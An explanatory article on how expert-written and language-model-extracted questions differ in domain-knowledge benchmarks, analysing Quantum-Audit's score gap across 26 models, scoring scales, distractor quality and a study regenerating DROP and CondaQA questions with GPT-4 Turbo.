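# Expert-written and model-extracted questions in domain-knowledge benchmarks: difficulty, meaning and combination

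## Two ways to write a question, and what a score gap can mean

A domain-knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions on a specialist subject, such as medicine, petroleum geology or quantum computing, with an agreed answer to each. Researchers put the questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and report the share that each model answers correctly. Specialists can write the questions themselves, or have a language model draft them from textbooks or research papers and then check the drafts. Both practices are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found newly handwritten questions in 43.3% of them and model-generated material in 31.2%. Only about a third relied on a single source.

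Models often score differently on expert-written and model-extracted questions in benchmarks that keep the two separate. In quantum computing, *Quantum-Audit* (Afane, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that top models score about 12 points lower on the expert-written half. This gap may mean that experts' questions probe deeper than model-extracted ones, but topic choice, weak wrong options or how the drafts were filtered can also produce it. Readers can't tell which from the two scores alone.

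In testing, an item is one question with its answer key and, if it is multiple-choice, its answer options. An expert-written item is one that a domain specialist wrote, including the answer. A model-extracted item, or generated item, is one that a language model drafted from a source text. Either kind is also expert-validated if experts have checked it and kept it.

### How the two kinds of item come about

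A multiple-choice item has a stem (the question text), a key (the right answer) and distractors (the wrong options). *Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) divides writing an item by hand into five steps: understand a text, find a sentence worth asking about, choose a word or phrase as the answer, write a question around it, and pick distractors from the text or its surroundings. An expert can also start without a text, from a mistake that students keep making or a surprising laboratory result.

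When a model writes questions, it starts from a passage. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026) describes one such pipeline. Software converted two textbooks and some open course material into plain text and split it into chapters of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, read each chapter and drafted 5 to 12 items, each with four options and an explanation of the correct answer. It was told not to copy sentences and to write questions that a reader could answer without the chapter. A verification step then checked for duplicate options, ambiguity and answers that the source did not support. Ermilov, a petrophysicist, checked 2 to 5 items per chapter by hand, and a batch review of all 505 items found one with a problem in its source.

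The drafts needed more repair than that last figure suggests. Ermilov had to rewrite about 55 items that still contained phrases such as "according to the chapter". The written reasons helped with the repair, because when the model could not give a coherent reason for its answer, the answer was often wrong or invented.

An invented example shows how much two questions about the same fact can differ. The fact comes from quantum error correction, where a code spreads information over many qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) so that a few faults do not corrupt it. A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of qubit errors that can change one valid encoded state into another without being detected. A code of distance d can always correct (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

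Suppose a paper states that a code of distance d can always correct (d − 1)/2 arbitrary qubit errors, rounded down. A model extracting a question from that sentence might write, "How many arbitrary qubit errors can a code of distance d always correct?" The correct answer is the formula, and the distractors are d, d − 1 and 2d + 1. An expert might write, "A laboratory replaces a distance-5 code with a distance-6 code. How many more arbitrary qubit errors can the new code always correct?" The correct answer is "none", because both codes correct two, and the distractors are "one", "two" and "three". A test-taker who remembers the formula can answer the extracted question immediately, but must apply the formula twice to answer the expert's question, where "one" is a tempting answer. A tired expert may still write the first kind of question, and a model with good instructions may write the second.

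Both questions in the pair test the same fact, but real benchmarks seldom hold the fact constant. It helps to ask separately who chose the fact, who worded the item and who validated it. In Ermilov's case, the textbook authors set the range of facts, GPT-5.2 chose among them and worded the items, and one petrophysicist validated them. If a professor instead gives a model a list of facts to turn into questions, the professor has chosen the facts and the model only words the items. Calling both sets "generated" hides this difference, and calling them "expert-validated" also hides that a model worded the items. Experts can also disagree about whether an item is valid. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark built from UK government health guidance, two experts judged the validity of 150 generated items. They agreed on 81%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39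 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

### What generated questions look like

*Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley-led study, compared the form of human and generated questions before any expert editing. Four models (Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o) each wrote four self-contained questions on each of the same 256 Wikipedia passages, for a total of 1,024 questions per model. The human questions came from two older collections: TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts, and HotpotQA, written by paid online workers who were asked for questions that need several facts to answer.

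| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about who someone is or who did something | 34.2% | 39.7% | 9.3–14.8% |
| Questions about a specific fact or figure | 10.5% | 9.5% | 18.3–30.5% |
| Questions asking for a description or explanation | 3.0% | 1.5% | 27.1–44.7% |
| Questions that compare or verify | 0.2% | 13.2% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Average answer length, in words | 2.0 | 2.2 | 7.3–13.7 |

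The answer lengths for the models were measured after trimming. The models' first answers were 24 to 35 words long, and Zhang and colleagues kept shortening them as long as GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the shorter version the same. Even after trimming, answering a generated question typically took several times as many words as answering a human-written one.

Question length differs less between the groups. TriviaQA questions average 14.0 words and HotpotQA questions 18.0, while three of the four models average between 15.3 and 17.6. The paper gives Llama's average as 23.6 words in one place and 18.5 in another, apparently for the same prompt, so its remark that Llama writes longer questions is hard to rely on. Generated questions varied less in length than human-written ones under all three prompt wordings.

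The human questions in HotpotQA also cluster around the start of the passage, probably because of how the workers did the job. The models' questions are spread over the whole passage, with slightly fewer at both ends. Each draws on 27% to 30% of the sentences, a little less than the 31% for HotpotQA.

Without the passage, a model could not properly answer about a quarter of the generated questions, a higher rate than for HotpotQA, which suggests that model-written questions are not necessarily easy. These findings don't apply directly to specialist benchmarks, because the questions were open-ended, the source was Wikipedia, the human writers were not domain experts and the models are now old. The models' tendency to write questions that call for descriptive answers still matters, because a descriptive answer becomes a long correct option when the question is converted to multiple choice.

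### Putting a number on a gap

Test designers describe a single item with two figures. The difficulty index is the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly. Despite its name, a higher index means an easier item, as the University of Florida's *Summary of Item Analysis Procedures* cautions. Discrimination is how well the item separates strong from weak test-takers. Teaching notes from the University of Delaware show how to estimate both quickly by ranking everyone by total score and comparing, say, the top ten with the bottom ten. If nine of the top ten and four of the bottom ten get the item right, the difficulty index is 13/20, or 0.65, and the discrimination is (9 − 4)/10, or 0.5. An item that every model answers correctly has a difficulty index of 1 and a discrimination of 0, so it doesn't help rank the models.

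Comparing two whole sets raises a different problem, because a ten-point gap means more near the top of the scale than in the middle.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the generated set | 90% | 60% |
| Score on the expert-written set | 80% | 50% |
| Gap in points | 10 | 10 |
| Gap in points, corrected for guessing | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Gap in log-odds, corrected for guessing | 0.86 | 0.56 |

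On the expert-written set, the strong model makes twice as many mistakes (20 per 100 questions instead of 10), while the weak one makes only a quarter more (50 instead of 40). Log-odds capture this difference. For a proportion correct p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of right answers per wrong answer. The strong model's log-odds therefore fall from ln 9, or 2.20, to ln 4, or 1.39.

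Frary's 1988 teaching module, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the long-standing correction for guessing as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number right, W the number wrong and C the number of options. The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks at random. With four options, a random picker gets on average one right for every three wrong, so the formula subtracts one right answer for every three wrong ones. If nobody leaves a blank, a proportion correct p becomes p − (1 − p)/3, or (p − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 25% becomes 0, and 90% becomes 86.7%. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the arts, applies the same adjustment to items with varying numbers of options.

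Frary thinks "correction for guessing" is a bad name because people rarely guess blindly. Someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each will get about 5 right and 10 wrong, which leaves 5 − 10/3, or 1.7 points, after the correction. So if one set of questions has distractors that are easier to rule out, the formula will not remove the advantage this gives. If the models answer every question, the formula will not change their ranking either, because it only rescales the scores. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) let 31 models abstain and penalised their wrong answers, and the ranking stayed close to the one from plain accuracy.

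### What the score is supposed to mean

A construct is the ability or knowledge that a test is meant to measure, here something like "knowledge of quantum computing". Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, which test designers still rely on, treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. Messick names two threats to validity. A test can leave out parts of the construct, or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which is called construct-irrelevant variance.

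Such variance can raise or lower scores. Dense prose in a chemistry test lowers the scores of poor readers who know their chemistry, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness comes from stray clues in the options, or from material that some test-takers already know well. A score gap between two item sets therefore does not show which set is flawed, if either is. The generated items may contain clues to the answers, or the expert-written ones may be confusing.

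Models do seem to score lower on badly written questions. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested language-model judges against human annotators, then used them to look for 19 writing faults in twelve benchmarks. Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more faults and 83% on the rest, and the difference was in the same direction in all eleven benchmarks where comparison was possible. Items from educators' exams had far fewer faults than those from crowdworkers or automatic methods. Among the benchmarks not drawn from educators' exams, the one that experts wrote with models had the fewest.

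Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious. For example, one can argue either way about whether a feel for the field's standard phrasing is part of knowing quantum computing. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed presented evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes assessing construct validity with the formal measurement models that psychologists use.

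### Rival explanations of a gap

Eight explanations for a score gap recur. Several can apply at once, and some raise scores on generated items while others lower them, so a gap of zero does not prove that two sets are alike.

Experts may ask about harder or rarer facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted how often answers appear in the training text of a small open model, and accuracy on the most frequent answers (51 or more documents) was more than double that on the rarest (1 to 5). How rare a fact is in a model's training text need not match how hard it is for people. On French trivia, in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five human players did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions, while models stayed near chance at every level on topics they did not know. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, found that Japanese quiz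 questions whose answers were missing from Wikipedia were harder for models than for people.

An item may also require more reasoning about a well-known fact, as the laboratory question above does. The scarcity of questions that ask for comparison or verification in the Berkeley-led study is consistent with this, though HotpotQA's writers were told to combine facts and the models were not.

A difference in topic mix can produce a score gap between two question sets even if a model does equally well on each topic in both. Afane and colleagues found that leading models scored above 90% on basic concepts but at best around 74% on quantum security. Suppose a model scores 90% on basics and 70% on security in both sets. If basics make up 70% of one set and 40% of the other, and security makes up the rest, the totals are 84% and 78%.

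Wrong options may be easier to rule out in one set than in the other. In Ermilov's first drafts, the correct answer was the single longest option in over 55% of items, compared with 25% expected by chance. The word "always" appeared only in wrong options and "may" only in correct ones. Rewriting reduced the 55% figure to 43.2%, so a model could still beat chance by choosing the longest option.

Familiar wording may help a model recall a fact that it would miss if the question used a different name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked for the same fact using different names for the person or thing in the question. Answers often flipped between right and wrong, more so for aliases and abbreviations than for small spelling changes. A question drafted from a paper may keep the paper's phrasing, which the tested model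 may have read. Familiar wording does not clearly help people. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), the AI-written questions stayed closer to the textbook than the instructor's did, but students averaged 74% on them and 83% on the instructor's.

Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on questions it generated itself. It is plausible because a model tends to ask about what it has picked out as important and to phrase the answer key as it would phrase an answer. The three models that drafted questions for Quantum-Audit are also among the 26 it tests. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear sign of self-bias when GPT-4o judged answers to its own and other models' questions, but that was a side observation.

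Filtering can make a generated question set harder or easier. *ESGenius* (2025), a benchmark on sustainability, removes questions that a test model answers correctly and draws new ones. *HeurekaBench* (2026) drops multiple-choice items that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both get right. Such filters leave a harder set, especially for the models used to filter it. Reviewers who remove every question they find debatable may make the set easier, because the textbook cases remain.

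If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, a model that knows everything scores about 90%. An automatic check classed about 8% of items from the final version of the *Healthy LLMs?* pipeline as invalid, compared with 44% in a test sample from an early version. A model can also lose marks for a right answer when the key is correct but a distractor is also true. Balepur and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular exam benchmark with extra options written by a language model. In a question about how an element's atomic number changes, the key is "zero" and one of the added distractors is "does not change".

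## Quantum-Audit: 1,000 expert-written and 1,000 model-extracted questions

Quantum-Audit tests whether language models understand the concepts of quantum computing, rather than whether they can write quantum programs. Afane and colleagues, most of them at Fordham University, put together 2,700 questions. Of these, 2,000 are multiple-choice, with 1,000 written by experts and 1,000 extracted by a model. The 12-point gap is between these two sets. The remaining 700 questions have no answer options. Half ask for an explanation, and half contain a false premise that the model should reject, such as the claim that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring numbers, speeds up a much wider class of hard problems.

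### How the two halves came about

Quantum computing researchers wrote the expert half by reworking concepts from the literature into new questions. The two halves therefore differ more in who worded the questions than in whether they draw on published work.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 drafted questions for the other half from more than 200 research papers published between 1980 and 2026. The papers cover basic concepts, gates and circuits, quantum machine learning, distributed computing, security, error correction and algorithms, with 26 to 37 papers on each of these seven topics. Prompts without examples produced acceptable drafts, but the drafts became more relevant and accurate once the team added five good questions from the existing sets to the prompt. Those five were probably expert-written, since the experts' questions came first, in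 which case the models were partly imitating the experts' style.

The three models produced over 8,000 candidate questions, and the team kept about one in eight. They removed duplicates and questions about neighbouring fields, then reviewed the rest by hand. One rejected question shown in the paper asks which protocol secures ordinary web connections, which is general cybersecurity. Another asks what a non-positive "log-norm" of a matrix implies for a system of differential equations. This question is not easy, but it was removed because it belongs to classical mathematics. Filtering for relevance can therefore remove hard questions as well as easy ones.

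Experts validated every question in the final benchmark. Afane and colleagues do not report how many experts took part, how often they disagreed or how many answer keys they changed. They describe the checks on the two halves differently. The experts' own questions went through several rounds of verification for correctness and "appropriate difficulty", while the extracted ones had to meet the benchmark's general quality standards. If the team checked difficulty only in the expert half, part of the gap between the halves results from how the benchmark was designed.

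### The gap in 26 models

The team tested 26 models. They range from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the time, down to models small enough to run on a laptop. All 26 scored lower on the expert-written half. The table gives the published scores of eight of them, with the gap between the two halves calculated on three scales.

| Model | Expert-written | Model-extracted | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Gap in log-odds, corrected for guessing |
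|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 11.2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.7% | 89.8% | 12.1 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.6% | 88.1% | 12.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 87.6% | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 87.2% | 12.8 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.6% | 82.9% | 10.3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 75.9% | 18.6 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
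| gemma-2-2b-it | 40.1% | 57.6% | 17.5 | 0.71 | 1.12 |

Chance does not explain a gap of this size. With 1,000 items on each side, the 95% margin of error on Opus's 11.2-point gap is about 3 points either way, treating the items as random draws from a larger pool. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus has the smallest gap of the 26 models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has the largest. The average gap is 14.1 points. Afane and colleagues give the range as 10 to 15 points, but eight of the weaker models lose more than 15.

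Weak models seem to lose the most accuracy on the expert-written half when the gap is measured in percentage points, though much of that comes from the scale. Opus gets 8.6 answers right for every wrong one on the extracted half and 3.6 on the expert-written half, so its odds of a right answer fall by a factor of 2.4. Llama-3.1-8B goes from 3.1 right answers per wrong one to 1.3, which is nearly the same factor. For gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, the factor is 2.0. Over all 26 models, the gap in log-odds ranges from 0.60 to 0.93, and by this measure the weakest models lose slightly less than the strongest.

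Correcting for guessing reverses this pattern again. Random guessing on four-option items would score 25%, so gemma-2-2b-it's drop to 40.1% removes most of its lead over chance. After the correction, the gaps range from 0.67 to 1.12, and the two weakest models have the largest. Each gap is uncertain by about 0.2 or 0.3 either way. Whether strong or weak models lose more therefore depends on the scale, and the safest description is a fairly uniform shift in difficulty.

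The two halves also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Fourteen models hold the same place on both halves. The largest moves are three places: Phi-4-reasoning-plus falls from 11th on the expert-written half to 14th on the model-extracted half, and GPT-5 mini rises from 13th to 10th. A high correlation is unsurprising when the models range from a tiny one to Opus, because almost any sensible test would reproduce most of that order. But the top nine models, whose scores are close together, also keep their order, except that Opus and GPT-5.2 Pro swap first and second place.

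So the extracted half alone would have been enough to rank these models. But Opus gets about one in ten of the extracted questions wrong and more than one in five of the expert-written ones, so the two halves give quite different estimates of how often it gets quantum computing wrong.

### Where the gap might come from

Afane and colleagues suggest that the experts' questions demand deeper reasoning or cover concepts that appear less often in training data. They also suggest that the extracted questions may happen to match phrasing the models met in training. They ran no experiments to test these explanations. They argue that the gap comes from the material rather than particular models, because it appears in every model family. That is fair, but the material includes the facts, the reasoning, the wrong options and the answer keys, and differences in most of these could produce a gap across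 all families. The published numbers still allow some rough checks.

Opus scores 92.8% on basic concepts and 72.4% on security. For the mix of these two topics alone to explain why it scores 11.2 points lower on the expert-written half, security would have to make up about 55 percentage points more of that half than of the extracted half, and basic concepts about 55 points less.

The topics are almost certainly too small for that. All the published scores on basic concepts and security correspond to whole numbers of items out of 290 (Opus's 92.76% is 269 out of 290), and those on algorithms to whole numbers out of 280. These counts must cover both halves together. If they covered only the expert-written half, the three topics would leave 140 other items there, and gemma-2-2b-it would have got only 2 of them right. If they covered only the extracted half, Opus could not have reached its total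 there even with a perfect score on the remaining items. With 290 items, a topic can fill at most 29% of a half. Even if every basic concepts question were in the extracted half and every security question in the expert-written half, that would explain only about 6 (0.29 × 20) of Opus's 11.2 points.

The four topics without published scores could add to this if some are much harder than others. Opus must average about 86% across the four. Afane and colleagues do not report topic scores separately for the expert-written and model-extracted halves. According to its caption, their chart of topics counts the expert-written multiple-choice items together with the 700 open-ended and false-premise questions, so it does not show the topic mix of the expert-written multiple-choice items alone.

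Results from weak models make the topic explanation look less plausible. Gemma-2-2b-it scores only 7.6 points lower on security than on basic concepts, while the gap between its scores on the two halves is 17.5 points. Even if one half contained only security questions and the other only basic ones, the difference in topic would not reproduce that gap. The model also scores higher on the extracted half as a whole (57.6%) than on basic concepts (49.0%), as does Microsoft's phi-2 (60.9% and 49.3%).

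Comparing strong and weak models also gives slight evidence against rare facts as the main reason the expert-written questions are harder. Afane and colleagues attribute the low scores on security to a sparse and recent literature. The strongest models score about 20 points lower on that topic than on basic concepts, while the three weakest score less than 8 points lower, presumably because they know little about either. If the expert-written questions were harder for the same reason, the gap between them and the model-extracted questions should also be smaller for weak models. Instead, it is larger in points and nearly the same in log-odds. This doesn't rule out rarity, because every topic includes obscure facts.

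Accuracy rose when the team reran four models on 500 multiple-choice items in research or agent modes, which let a model search outside sources and work in several steps. Opus rose from 78.4% to 85.6% and Gemini 3 from 76.2% to 84.8%, and the average gain over five runs was 6.7 points. On the benchmark's website, Afane and colleagues describe these 500 items as expert-written, so Opus with a search tool still did worse on experts' questions than it did on extracted questions without one. The modes add reasoning time as well as facts, so the gain can't be credited to either alone. The team did not run them on the extracted half, where the models might have gained just as much.

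**Wrong answer keys** are a real risk in quantum benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) audited the automatic scoring of QuanBench, a test of quantum programming, and found defects behind both apparent passes and apparent failures. But wrong keys alone would produce a different pattern in Quantum-Audit. If the two halves were equally hard, about 13% of the experts' keys would have to be wrong to explain Opus's 11.2-point drop. The same 13% would lower gemma-2-2b-it's score by only about 6 points, because a model that often misses the right answer anyway loses fewer points to wrong keys. Its score actually dropped by 17.5 points. Some keys may well be wrong, but something else must be lowering the weak models' scores.

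**Weak distractors** fit the pattern better. Frary's formula assumes that a model either can answer an item or guesses at random. On that assumption, Opus can answer 71.2% of the expert-written items without guessing, and gemma-2-2b-it can answer 20.1%. Suppose each model can answer the same share of the extracted items without guessing, but on the rest it can rule out two of the three distractors and picks at random between the two remaining options.

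| Model | Actual gap in points | Gap if two distractors were useless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6 | 14.2 |
| phi-2 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 17.5 | 20.0 |

Poor distractors would therefore produce a gap of roughly the right size, and a larger one for weak models, but only if two of the three distractors on a typical item were ineffective. A gap of this size could thus arise even if the models knew the two halves equally well. The fit doesn't prove that poor distractors caused the gap, because easier facts would also raise every model's score.

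Afane and colleagues show how one extracted question was developed, and their example illustrates how distractors can get weaker during that process. The source idea is that quantum circuit synthesis breaks a unitary operation (the kind of reversible transformation a quantum computer performs) into a sequence of gates that a machine can carry out. The question asks for the main purpose of quantum circuit synthesis, and the correct option repeats the source idea almost phrase for phrase.

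The model had written six options, and the team kept four, as it did for every extracted item. It cut the options about simulating quantum circuits on ordinary computers and optimising algorithms for particular hardware because they describe "related but distinct processes". Researchers do both, and a student who half remembers the term might well choose one of them. One of the three remaining distractors describes turning a quantum circuit into a classical one by "removing superposition properties", which is not a recognisable procedure. Another describes merging matrices "without gate decomposition", which is close to the opposite of the answer. The correct option is also the longest, at 18 words against 12 or 13 for the others, which is the same clue Ermilov found in the petroleum questions.

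The cut may still have been right. Circuit synthesis often targets the gates that a particular machine supports, so the option about hardware was arguably also correct. A nearly correct option makes a good distractor, but it can turn out to be a correct answer, so a cautious reviewer will tend to remove it.

The expert-written items do not look obviously better in this respect. The paper prints four multiple-choice items in French or Spanish translation. The translated set is the 500-item subset, so these should be the experts' work. One asks which classical algorithm usually follows the quantum step of Shor's algorithm. The answer is continued fraction expansion, and the distractors are Dijkstra's algorithm (which finds shortest paths), Monte Carlo integration and binary search. Another asks how quantum differential privacy differs from the classical kind, and again the correct option is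 the longest. A reader who remembers the relevant paper can answer all four without further reasoning. Four examples are too few to judge 1,000 items, but these do not support the idea that the experts' questions require deeper thought.

On the open-ended questions, which experts also wrote, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 81.4% and Opus 79.7%, slightly higher than on the expert-written multiple-choice questions. Open-ended questions are normally harder because there are no options to guess from or eliminate. These questions may be easier, the marking may have been generous, or the experts' options may give strong models little help. Not all nine models that took this part scored higher on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 73.7% on multiple choice to 64.4%.

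Familiar phrasing may explain part of the gap between expert-written and extracted questions, and translation gives a rough idea of how much wording can matter. Four of the top models average 77.4% on the English expert-written half. On the translated subset, they average 71.0% in Spanish and 69.4% in French, a drop of 6 to 8 points with the same facts and options. Language models did the translating, so mistranslation may account for some of the drop, and translating a question changes it far more than paraphrasing does. Even so, wording can evidently move scores by more than half the size of the gap. Rewording the extracted questions so that they no longer follow their source papers would be a more direct test.

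**Self-bias.** The three models that drafted questions have gaps of 12.5 to 12.8 points, close to those of models with similar scores (12.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 13.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). This comparison is a weak check for self-bias, because if each model drafted a third of the extracted questions and scored 3 points higher on its own, its score on all the extracted questions would rise by only 1 point.

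Quantum-Audit has no matched pairs in which an expert and a model each write a question about the same fact. The author, the fact, the wording and the options all change at once between its two halves. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, comes closer to a matched comparison by rewriting existing questions while holding the required knowledge fixed. GPT-5.5 audits each rewritten question against eleven criteria. For example, the question must still need knowledge at the level of the original, exactly one option must be correct, and test-takers must not be able to find the answer by a shortcut. The auditing model must solve the question before judging it, without access to the reasoning of the model that wrote it. Human annotators then apply five more criteria.

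### The human baseline

Human scores could have helped explain the gap between the two halves. If specialists showed the same gap, the simplest conclusion would be that the experts had written harder questions. Equal scores from specialists on both halves would suggest a cause specific to models, such as their familiarity with the phrasing.

Afane and colleagues surveyed 43 people from universities and quantum research groups, using 30 questions drawn from all seven topics. They do not report how many of the 30 were expert-written and how many were model-extracted, or give separate human scores for the two kinds. They also do not give the models' scores on the same 30 questions, so every comparison sets people's scores on a short test against models' scores on a long one.

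The survey suggests that the questions measure real knowledge. The appendix lists individual results for the first 20 respondents. All seven with a doctorate scored at least 73.3%, and none of the six with only a bachelor's degree scored above 53.3%. One newcomer to the field answered 7 of 30 correctly, slightly fewer than the 7.5 expected from guessing on four-option questions.

The average expert score is less clear. The main text gives 74.6%, while the appendix, which defines experts as people with at least five years' experience, gives 79.4%. Five of the 20 listed respondents have that much experience, and their scores of 24 to 26 out of 30 average 82.7%. The paper also gives an average of 57.2% for all respondents, but the 20 listed scores average 62.8%. The printed averages may include the other 23 respondents, though the paper does not say so.

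Whether the best model beats the experts depends on these differences. Opus scores 84.0% on the two equally weighted halves combined, above all three expert averages. On the expert-written half it scores 78.4%, which is above the expert average of 74.6% but below those of 79.4% and 82.7%. If most of the 30 survey questions were expert-written, the comparison using only that half is fairer, and the claim that top models exceed experts becomes doubtful. With only 30 questions, the 95% margin for one person who scores 80% is also wide, at about 14 points either way.

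### Discrepancies in the paper, and newer models

Several other figures in the paper are inconsistent. Quantum-Audit has 1,200 human-authored questions according to the related-work section, but 1,000 expert-written multiple-choice questions and 700 questions in other formats according to the rest of the paper. In the text on translation, Afane and colleagues write that models do consistently better in French than in Spanish, but then give a higher average for Spanish. The top score for security is 73% in the abstract, 74.1% in the table of topic scores and 76% on the website.

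The scores without research modes are also odd. Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each score the same, to the decimal, on the 500-item subset as on all 1,000 expert-written items. Three exact matches would be surprising if the team had drawn the subset at random and scored it separately. Either the team chose the subset to mirror the full set, or it reused the full-set scores. If it reused them, the gains from research modes are less certain than they look, because the scores without them may be off by a point or more.

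None of this affects the main gap, which is based on the table of 26 models. In that table, at least, the arithmetic is consistent, since every combined score is the exact mean of the scores on the two halves.

The models in that table are now about a year old or older. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* reports that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solves 98.7% of the standard tasks in Qiskit HumanEval, a test of quantum programming, while the best result on the hard version is 63.8%. Newer models could similarly approach a perfect score on Quantum-Audit's extracted half before they do on the expert-written half. GPT-5.2 Pro was already within about ten points of a perfect score on the extracted half, and had about twice as far to go on the expert-written half. As scores rise, the gap in points would narrow even if the gap in log-odds stayed the same.

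## DROP and CondaQA rewritten by a language model

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) make a better-controlled comparison than Quantum-Audit's. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo passages from two human-written reading tests and had it write new questions to the same specification. Seven models then answered both versions. The generated questions were mostly easier, with scores averaging about 20 points higher on one test and 9 on the other, though the larger gap depends heavily on which human-written questions were compared.

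### The two tests

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests reasoning about quantities. Paid online workers wrote its 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of which summarize American football games or recount history. Most questions require adding, subtracting, counting, sorting or comparing. For one question, the reader must work out how many adherents a movement had left after it gathered about 60,000 and lost 75% of them. Workers could submit a question only if BiDAF, a reading model from 2017, got it wrong.

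CondaQA (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tests reasoning about negation. Its 36 crowdworkers chose Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and wrote questions about what follows from it. They earned bonuses for creative questions and got more than 15 rounds of expert feedback over about seven months. Nearly all the answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know".

The CondaQA workers also rewrote each passage in three ways. One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything a musician owned, with the exception of a guitar and a car, and the question is whether the musician could use the guitar afterwards. The answer is yes. The paraphrase edit changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the answer stays yes. In the scope edit, the exception covers only the car, so the answer becomes no. The affirmative edit removes the negation, and if the guitar and the car now burn with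 everything else, the answer is again no.

The question and its four passages form a bundle, and bundle consistency is the share of bundles in which a model answers correctly for every passage. A model that ignores the edits and always answers yes would score 50% for accuracy on this bundle and zero for consistency. Even a model with an independent 80% chance of answering correctly for each passage would get all four right only 41% of the time.

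DROP's bundles are smaller and have different writers. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), language-processing researchers edited existing DROP questions by hand, for example by adding a reasoning step, and a model must get both the original and the edited version right. One original question asks how much more a painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. The edited version asks how much more a 2016 sale brought in than those two combined.

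### Getting valid questions out of GPT-4 Turbo

Gill and colleagues call an item valid if it follows the annotation guidelines. For instance, a CondaQA question must be about an implication of the negated statement, not just repeat its content. This definition of validity is much narrower than Messick's, and a very easy item can meet it.

Valid questions took several rounds of prompt writing. After each round, one of the three researchers judged 16 questions.

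| Version of the prompt | Valid, CondaQA | Valid, DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written for the human workers | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| New prompt written from scratch | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Eight questions per passage, keeping the first to pass automatic filters | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| Improved filters | 81.2% | 43.8% |
| Examples of reasoning types added | 37.5% (dropped) | 75.0% |
| One more filter | not tried | 100% |
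| Best version, larger sample | 72.8% | 88.7% |

For CondaQA, the prompt had GPT-4 Turbo identify what the passage negates, reverse the negation, consider what the negation implies, and only then write a question. Each filter was another call to a language model, and one of them discarded questions that restated the negation. For DROP, the last filter discarded questions that needed outside knowledge, such as a player's statistics. A list of reasoning types helped a lot on DROP but hurt a lot on CondaQA, so what works for one benchmark may not work for another. The decrease in the last row is to be expected after picking the best of several prompts on 16 questions each.

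One of the researchers discarded the model's invalid questions. Three paid annotators then answered each remaining question, and the team kept those on which at least two agreed. This left 59 generated questions for CondaQA and 66 for DROP. The answer keys therefore came from people, whereas in most generated benchmarks a model writes them too.

### What researchers thought of the questions

Gill and colleagues also asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to imagine they were building a benchmark. The participants saw a human-written and a generated question side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better met the specification.

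The participants preferred the generated questions by a small margin on CondaQA and DROP. Converted to counts, the published percentages are 11 wins to 10 on CondaQA and 8 to 6 on DROP, with the remaining pairs tied. For DROP's edited questions, the human versions won 11 to 6. The participants judged 20 of the 31 generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 18 of the 31 human-written ones, even though the human-written questions had been through months of feedback and checking.

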